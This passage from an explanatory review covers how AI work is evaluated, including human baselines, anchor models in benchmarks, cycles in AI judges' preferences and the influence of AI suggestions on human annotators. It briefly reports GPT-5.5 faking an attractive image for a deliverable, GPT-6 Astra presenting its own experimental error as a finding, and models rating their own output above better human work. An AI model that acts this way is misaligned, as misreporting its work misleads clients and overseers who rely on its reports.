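The same update describes an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The evaluators set its threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched that of human judges, at about 3%. On two newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, where humans passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety attributes the extra passes to the judge's poor command of professional software. For one project, GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture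 of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it looked nothing like the picture. An AI judge can therefore treat a baseline very differently from a person, even after its developers have matched its average score to human judgments.

The Remote Labor Index also has judges choose between two AI deliverables while they can see the human's. Seeing the human's work could reverse their choice through reference dependence, as in the psychologists' job-choice problem. Judges could answer first, second or equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time. There was no version without the human deliverable, so it is unclear from these figures whether it made judges more consistent or changed which AI they preferred.

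### When models usually beat the human

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used feedback to train a small summarisation model, and people preferred its summaries to Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The comparison with humans was a good way to show that the feedback had helped, but it was less informative about how good the summaries were, because many Reddit users had put little effort into theirs.

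The researchers therefore also asked labelers to rate summaries on a seven-point scale. Labelers gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a larger model trained on feedback and to 23% of the human references. The model was clearly ahead of the human baseline, but more than half of its summaries still had room for improvement.

A win rate has the same limitation for professional work, because it doesn't measure how much better the preferred deliverable was or whether either was good. If a model beats professionals 90% of the time, it might lose the other 10% because its slides were slightly plainer or because it made a dangerous mistake.

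Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. Nearly half rated the model's work as acceptable but weaker. If the sample was typical and the deliverables that didn't lose were usable, roughly 80% of GPT-5's work was at least acceptable, about twice its win rate. This estimate is rough, partly because the rating categories referred to "the model completion", so the second group of experts apparently knew which work was the AI's.

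Disagreement between judges also limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose one deliverable is better in every comparison, and each expert independently picks the wrong one 18% of the time. Two experts would agree about 70% of the time, as they did in GDPval. A model that was better on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and further improvement wouldn't raise its win rate. The real ceiling is probably higher, since experts should make fewer mistakes as the difference becomes more obvious.

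Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models, so that the win rate never reaches a limit. This would keep the test sensitive, since models are hard to tell apart when the baseline is too weak or too strong, but the score would no longer show how models compare with professionals. A model's win rate could fall from 90% to 50% just because the baseline had changed.

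### Epoch AI's employee standard

Another option is to grade the work against a fixed standard, as Epoch AI did with its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task without human help.

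In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked the models' work against a list of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The paper reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It presented this as a finding about the models.

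In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also ranked their own output above better human work, which is another reason not to let them judge comparisons with a professional.

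A fixed standard doesn't depend on how good one professional's work is, so a model gets no credit for beating poor work. It can also show that a model is improving long after the model would have started to win most comparisons. But the percentage of requirements met is easy to misread. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may mostly reflect the easier requirements, and it doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to use. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

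The standard can stay fixed while the tasks change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but it lowers the average score and makes "no model met the standard" more likely to remain true. The standard also reflects what one organisation expects, and real employees may not always meet it. Grading employees' work on the same tasks, mixed in with the models' and unlabelled, would show how far a typical employee falls short of 100%.

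## Ranking many models against one fixed model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks, score each AI model by how often its answers beat those of one fixed model, the anchor. Language models judge the answers. Researchers then check the resulting ranking against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer.

Using an anchor reduces the number of judgments needed. Comparing all pairs of 22 models takes 231 match-ups, while using one model as the anchor and comparing the others with it takes 21. At 750 prompts per match-up, that is 15,750 judgments instead of 173,250. Adding a new model takes one more match-up instead of 22.

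AlpacaEval's anchor is GPT-4 Turbo. The original Arena-Hard, as described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, used 500 prompts, a GPT-4 judge and an early version of GPT-4 as the anchor. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported that the benchmark agreed with Chatbot Arena's rankings 98.6% of the time and cost $20 per evaluation.

Chatbot Arena also has a reference model, but uses it only to set the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes how the site fixes the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and shifts all the other scores by the same amount as Mixtral's. This can't change the ranking. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, every comparison includes the anchor, so the choice of anchor can affect how the models rank.

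### Strong models make poor anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 anchors on a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts. Five AI judges each compared all 231 pairs of models, making more than 850,000 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models using all pairs, then ranked them again once for each anchor, using only the comparisons with that anchor.

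They measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Anchor | τ with the all-pairs ranking | τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (middle of the ranking) | 0.957 | 0.514 |
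| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (near the bottom) | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 (top) | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 5 of the 231 model pairs came out in the opposite order to the all-pairs ranking, compared with 21 when o3 was the anchor. o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges, whether its ranking was compared with the all-pairs ranking or the human one.

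The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. As an anchor, Llama 4 Maverick did badly with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but reached 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the weak model Falcon 40B was the worst anchor at 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the one AlpacaEval uses, was second worst at 0.782.

DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a τ of only 0.495 with the human ranking, hardly better than an average anchor's, despite using eleven times as many judgments. Most of the disagreement with people therefore comes from the judge, and changing the anchor can do little to reduce it. Some anchors matched the human ranking better than the all-pairs ranking did, including Qwen3 235B, which was poor at reproducing the all-pairs ranking. With 22 anchors to choose from, a few would do well by luck.

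Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The "often more" is doubtful because they compare the gap between the best and worst of 22 anchors with the same gap for only five judges, and a larger group will usually have a wider gap. The standard deviation is a fairer measure. For agreement with the human ranking, it was between 0.04 and 0.07 across anchors, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across the five judges' all-pairs rankings.

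An earlier study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also found that strong models make poor anchors. It used each of 18 models in turn as the anchor. For most strong judges, the better the anchor was, the less the ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's. The study also found that, with a strong judge, using one anchor instead of comparing all pairs reduces agreement with the human ranking only slightly. On Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's τ with the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.82, while the weaker GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.67 to 0.58. These figures are well above those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, probably in part because the 18 models differed more in quality and so were easier to rank.

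### Why a strong anchor wastes judgments

A benchmark with one anchor never compares two candidates directly. Their order depends only on the prompts where they get different verdicts against the anchor. If both lose to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt doesn't help rank them.

Suppose that a share p of the models beat the anchor on a prompt and that there are no ties. If we pick two models at random, the chance that the first wins and the second loses is about p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so:

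chance of different verdicts ≈ 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

This is highest, at 50%, when half the models beat the anchor. It falls to 32% when 20% or 80% of them do, and to under 10% when 5% or 95% do. (In a small group the true figure is slightly higher. If 10 of 21 models beat the anchor, it is 52%.)

The value of p can differ from prompt to prompt, so an anchor that wins about half its comparisons can still be a poor choice. For example, it could beat every model on half the prompts and lose to every model on the rest, in which case no prompt would separate any two models. If p were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, two models would get different verdicts on 33% of prompts on average.

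o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With plain wins and losses, those prompts would be useless for ranking the others, and at most about half the pairs could get different verdicts on each of the remaining 250. That puts the overall share at 17% or less.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured a share of 45% for o3 and 61% for the best anchor, o3 Mini. The figure for o3 Mini exceeds the supposed maximum of one half because Arena-Hard's judges give five verdicts, from a clear loss through a tie to a clear win. Two models that both lose to o3 still get different verdicts if one loses slightly and the other clearly. The chance that two models get different verdicts is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. If the models are split evenly among clear wins, slight wins, slight losses and clear losses, that chance is 75%.

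These extra differences may not be very useful. Gao and colleagues found that rankings based on five-level verdicts usually agreed less with Chatbot Arena than rankings based on a plain choice. When GPT-4o judged responses to AlpacaEval prompts, τ fell from 0.75 with a plain choice to 0.50 with five levels. Their method counted a clear win as three slight ones, which may have caused some of the drop, and a few judges did better with five levels. But a judge's distinction between a slight and a clear loss can be mostly noise, which also makes verdicts differ.

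### How many prompts a comparison needs

Call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts on it. The sign test, a simple statistical test, ignores the other prompts and counts how often each model got the better verdict. Suppose the better model does so on 55% of informative prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate how many prompts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equally good:

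N ≈ [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. If only 45% of prompts are informative, the benchmark needs about 1,370 prompts (617 / 0.45) to get 617 informative ones, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | All prompts needed with o3 Mini as anchor (61% informative) | All prompts needed with o3 as anchor (45% informative) |
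|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Changing the anchor has a modest effect on which differences a benchmark can detect, because the required number of prompts rises steeply as the models get closer. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a share of about 57% with o3 as the anchor and about 56% with o3 Mini.

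A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. In a simulation with an average anchor, it needed 930 prompts to detect the 5-point edge, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Arena-Hard still has fewer than 930 prompts.

Developers often care about small differences between models, for example when they compare two versions of the same model. Gao and colleagues looked only at pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena ratings were within about 40 points of each other. At a 40-point gap, the better model should win about 56% of votes. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval prompts, agreement with the human ranking was about 25 points lower for these pairs than for all pairs, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

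Comparing two models through an anchor takes more judgments than comparing them directly. A direct comparison without ties needs 617 judgments to detect a 55% win rate, while comparing each model with o3 instead takes 1,372 judgments per model. With 22 models, comparing all pairs on 617 prompts each would take about 143,000 judgments, while comparing 21 of them with o3 on 1,372 prompts each takes about 29,000. When there are many models, even a bad anchor reduces the number of judgments needed, provided the benchmark has enough prompts. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a fixed budget is better spent on more prompts than on more comparisons per prompt.

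More prompts don't fully make up for a bad anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings made with the average anchor agreed with the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking did once there were about 600 prompts, but rankings made with o3 as the anchor still agreed much less. The share of informative prompts explained 59% of the variation in how well anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking, so something else about the anchor must matter too.

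Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend skipping the anchor when there are three models or fewer, since comparing all pairs then takes no more work. If the goal is to improve on an existing method, that method is the natural baseline. For a full leaderboard, they advise choosing a mid-ranked model, checking it on a small sample, and publishing its share of informative prompts. Estimates of that share from ten prompts had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results when at least eight models were compared.

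A baseline model that starts in the middle of the ranking falls behind as stronger models are released. On the original Arena-Hard, o1-mini reached an average score of 0.79 against the early GPT-4 used as the baseline, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal. Human baselines have the same problem once models overtake them.

### Judgments that form a cycle

If model A beats the anchor and the anchor beats model B, the benchmark ranks A above B. But a judge who compared A and B directly might prefer B. Such preferences are called intransitive, and they are a problem for any ranking based on one anchor, however many prompts it uses.

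*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance by this measure. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that several later studies also found intransitivity to be common, to vary by task and to be worse with weaker judges.

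The cycles mostly disappeared in the averages, and Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The win rates still differed slightly from what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

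When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, two lists agreed on the rank of 61% of models. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to intransitivity, but a perfectly transitive judge could also produce some of it. Strong and weak anchors leave few prompts that help distinguish the other models, so models that are nearly equal will swap places by chance.

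The order of the answers caused some of the cycles. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4 Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or letting it declare ties, made cycles more common.

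Some cycles remained even where the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria, like people's, can shift from pair to pair when the answers are close in quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the related explanation that a model may switch between several orderings, which makes its combined choices look incoherent even though each ordering is consistent.

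Averages can even form a cycle when no single prompt does:

| Prompt (invented) | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A perfectly consistent judge can prefer model A to model B on two of three prompts, B to C on two, and C to A on two. No overall order is then correct. If C is the anchor, B scores 67% and A scores 33%, even though A beats B. Social choice theorists have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are very common among nearly equal options.

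### More anchors or better opponents

The most direct remedy is to compare all pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. When Xu and colleagues did this for 20 models, τ with the human ranking rose from 0.82 to 0.86, after adjusting for judges' tendency to prefer long answers. About four more of the 190 pairs were therefore in the right order. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons with a single anchor wouldn't help, because it ranks the models in the same order as their win rates.

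Adaptive matching needs fewer comparisons. Xu and colleagues' version chooses a new model's next opponent based on its results so far, much as someone looking up a word opens a dictionary in the middle and then moves forwards or backwards. Placing a model among 22 takes about five match-ups, and the results were nearly as good as those from comparing all pairs. The method should also reduce the waste described above, since most opponents are close to the new model in strength.

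A benchmark can also keep several fixed anchors. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) compares each new model's translations between Japanese and English with those of 20 frozen models, chosen so that their win rates are spaced fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%. Testing a model on 70 passages takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $7. The score depends only on the new model and the frozen set, so adding other models later doesn't change it.

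Because the spread is wide, almost any new model will be close to some anchor but not to most of the others. If two good models each beat a weak anchor 96% of the time, they can get different verdicts on at most 8% of passages. The benchmark has only 70 passages, which limits how well it represents translation in general. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also one of the 20 anchors and has the second-highest win rate among them. It may deserve that place, or it may be favouring its own answers.

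*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes a cheaper compromise that uses a weak, a medium and a strong anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding random anchors improved the ranking, but by less than the difference in ranking quality between using a random anchor and using the strongest model as the anchor. A developer with a limited budget should therefore start by choosing a good anchor.

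None of these methods corrects for a judge whose preferences differ from people's. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) had AI judges compare a new model with 19 others that already had scores from human votes, then used a statistical method to place the new model on the human scale. It treated each of 20 models as the new one in turn, and the margin of error included the model's human score in only 14 cases.

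### Comparisons can exaggerate an AI judge's biases

These benchmarks rely entirely on comparisons, and AI judges seem easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that an AI judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in 35% of comparisons, but its preference changed only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately.

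The rewriting might have improved some of those answers. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues asked judges only about formatting and used pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, which a program could check. Judges who compared the answers declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, while judges who scored them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93%. Identical scores were correct here, but a judge that gave almost every answer the same score would also pass this test.

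Separate scoring does seem to have that weakness. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ordinary pairs and on 319 misleading ones, in which the worse answer looked good but didn't follow the instructions. It measured how often the judge agreed with human labels.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
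|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparing answers improved accuracy on ordinary pairs and reduced it on misleading ones, though not by much for GPT-4o. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, but the judge still picked it. Having GPT-4o mini assess each answer separately before comparing them raised its accuracy on misleading pairs to 78% but lowered it slightly on ordinary pairs, to 64%.

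Forced choices can also make a trivial difference look like a real one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's separate scores for two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. When it had to pick a winner, its choice changed on many questions when the researchers repeated the comparison.

This suggests that in a benchmark with one anchor, the anchor's style matters as well as its quality. If the anchor writes plainly, a model that sounds more confident could gain a few wins it wouldn't get against a confident anchor. The effect would be more serious if developers used the win rate as a reward in training. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these experiments varied the anchor's style.

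### Human judges

The formula for informative prompts and the sample sizes are purely statistical, so they apply equally to human judges. Averages can also form a cycle with human judges, even when every judgment is consistent. Uninformative comparisons waste more time when people make them. At GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison, separating two close models through an anchor as strong as o3 would take over 2,700 hours of expert time.

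Another statistical result that doesn't depend on the judge comes from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the win rate between two models depends on how their possible answers are paired. The researchers proved that using the same random numbers for every model can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited data.

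The measured rates of cycles, the effects of answer order and the figures for misleading answers all come from AI judges, and human judges could be better or worse. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample, but the votes as a whole didn't fit a single ordering. Some of the inconsistencies could be due to chance, since close win rates are easily reversed.

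Stronger evidence about people comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between related models were more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. The effect was largest for versions of the same model, where the actual win rate was about 76% when the predicted rate was 70%. A likely reason is that similar answers share most of their features, so voters decide on the few details that differ, but the researchers couldn't rule out that groups of voters with different tastes produce the same pattern.

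If the anchor is an older version of one of the candidates, the newer version will probably get a higher win rate than an equally good unrelated model. People also declared ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models, so fewer votes show which version is better. Correcting for the win-rate advantage hardly changed Chatbot Arena's ranking, where each model meets many opponents, but a benchmark with one anchor has no other opponents to offset it.

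## Seeing a machine's answer first, or answering first oneself

An AI's answer may influence people more if they see it before they have formed a view of their own. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 312 people estimated quantities. Those who saw a starting number before the relevant information were anchored more strongly than those who saw it afterwards. On average, their estimates were 51% as far from the starting number as the true value was, compared with 68% for the other group. The averages and spreads imply a standardised difference of about 0.8, although the paper gives 0.52.

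Developers who use AI to help annotators can show them a model's answer to check, or have them answer first and then reveal the model's answer. Annotators may defer to the model if they see its answer first, or cling to their own answer if they have already given one.

### Labels that a model suggested

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

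One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56% to 65% |
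| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score was higher only because different labels counted as right. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions instead.

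The suggestions didn't save time, although the groups that saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra seconds. People with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the simple comprehension questions about as often as everyone else. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI didn't notably change how helpful people found them.

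A majority vote can turn a moderate influence on individual annotators into a much larger shift in the final labels, so the annotators needn't have been very deferential to produce these results. Suppose each annotator accepts each of the model's labels with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 45%, a majority of five accepts 41% of the labels. If it is 75%, a majority accepts 90%. The real figures don't fit this exactly, because some labels are more plausible than others.

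It is harder to say whether the labels got worse. The task had no independent right answers, and someone choosing from 20 labels can easily miss one. GPT-4 applied about 460 labels, while the unassisted majority applied about 330. If the assisted majority accepted over 80% of GPT-4's labels, it must have applied more labels than the unassisted majority, and some of the extra ones may have been correct but overlooked by people working without assistance.

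Other changes look less like reminders. Unassisted annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which moved this motivation from the rarest of the personal motivations to joint second most common. Schroeder and colleagues point out that this could change an analyst's conclusion about the community. By the paper's count, GPT-4 had applied the label only 12 times, so annotators may have picked up the idea from its suggestions and used it more freely than the model did.

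Scoring each model on the labels people chose after seeing the other model's suggestions would help separate reminders from deference. The test would be imperfect because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people. But if GPT-4 scored 0.79 only on labels people chose after seeing its own suggestions, it would be hard to argue that the suggestions had simply made people more accurate.

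### Missed errors and needless corrections

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. They measured undercorrection, the share of wrong figures that people accepted, and overcorrection, the share of correct figures that people rejected.

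When checking suggested figures, people noticed 82% of those with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, errors that were visible in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the subject to spot, in this case by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, presumably because rejecting a figure took more work. Beck and colleagues stress this drawback, but these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

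Early experience with the AI had no clear effect. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, yet the two groups handled the next seven about equally well. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help either.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more figures that were right. It would be a mistake to conclude that developers should always recruit sceptics, because the value of scepticism depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong:

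accuracy = 1 − w × undercorrection − (1 − w) × overcorrection

In the seven tables that counted, four suggestions were wrong, so w, the share of wrong suggestions, was 57%. At that rate, a sceptic who misses 20% of errors and rejects 30% of right answers would judge 76% of suggestions correctly, while a more trusting person who misses 40% of errors and rejects 20% of right answers would judge 69% correctly. If only 10% of suggestions were wrong, the trusting person would be more accurate, by 78% to 71%.

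Nobody in this experiment worked without suggestions, so it can't tell us whether people would have done better alone.

### Scores displayed beside the options

Choosing between two outputs is a different task from labelling an excerpt or checking a figure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether a displayed number can change such a choice, though the options were paths across a grid rather than text.

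Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. One group of 39 people saw each path's partial return, which is the number of points it collected. Another group of 43 saw its regret, which is how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. A control group of 42 saw neither number. The two numbers can rank a pair of paths differently, for example when one path picks up a coin and the other heads straight for the goal.

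The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but each group's choices followed the number it had seen more closely than the control group's choices did. Reward functions fitted to these choices, using the measure each group had seen, led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's choices. The exception was partial return with the largest training sets, where the two did equally well.

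Changing the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly towards the path with more points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift. Each version had only nine participants, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful because it brings people's choices closer to what the training algorithm assumes. The numbers displayed in their game were correct, but an existing reward model's scores are estimates. If a developer showed raters those scores and the raters followed them in the same way, the old model's mistakes would end up in the new training data.

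### Diagnosing before the AI's advice appears

Answering first should protect people from this kind of influence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers.

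When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. The study had few participants, so this difference is only weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.07).

The researchers ran a sharper test by comparing findings just above and just below 60% confidence, the level at which the AI began flagging them. Such findings should be about equally likely to be real. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start, and by 11 points among those who diagnosed first. The second group hardly changed its diagnoses after seeing the flags, so most of its jump must come from the X-rays themselves. The difference between the groups, roughly 13 points, is therefore an estimate of the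 flag's influence.

Most of the influence was on less serious findings. For conditions that needed urgent care, the two groups reported flagged findings at nearly the same rate, 67% and 65%.

Seeing the AI first also made the radiologists agree with each other more. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for the group that diagnosed first. But the two groups' accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The AI's own accuracy was 94%, measured against the majority verdict of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

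The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, or about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI's flags. Revising so few seems unreasonable, because the AI was usually right when they disagreed. The group's final decisions differed from the AI's in 11% of cases, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The AI alone was therefore right in about 7.5% of all cases and the radiologists alone in about 3.5%, which means the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

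Stubbornness or inconvenience could explain the low number of revisions. Radiologists had to reopen a finished X-ray case to change anything, and several found the extra step annoying. Those who diagnosed first said the AI had been useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Surprisingly, both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

### Other ways to delay the advice

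Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after answering themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three delayed designs combined. They identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the delayed designs. The delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may have come from time to think or control over the advice rather than from committing to an answer.

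A delay also didn't prevent the harm from wrong AI advice. People who saw wrong advice after a delay got 27% of the questions right, compared with 49% on the same questions for people who never saw any AI advice.

Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of other studies with lay participants as mixed. In one, by Green and Chen, people who made a provisional prediction before seeing an algorithm's became slightly more accurate. Another found no difference between the two orders.

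### How much weight people give their first answer

Researchers who study advice often use what they call a judge–advisor system, in which people answer, receive advice and then answer again. With numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If someone estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45, the weight is 0.25.

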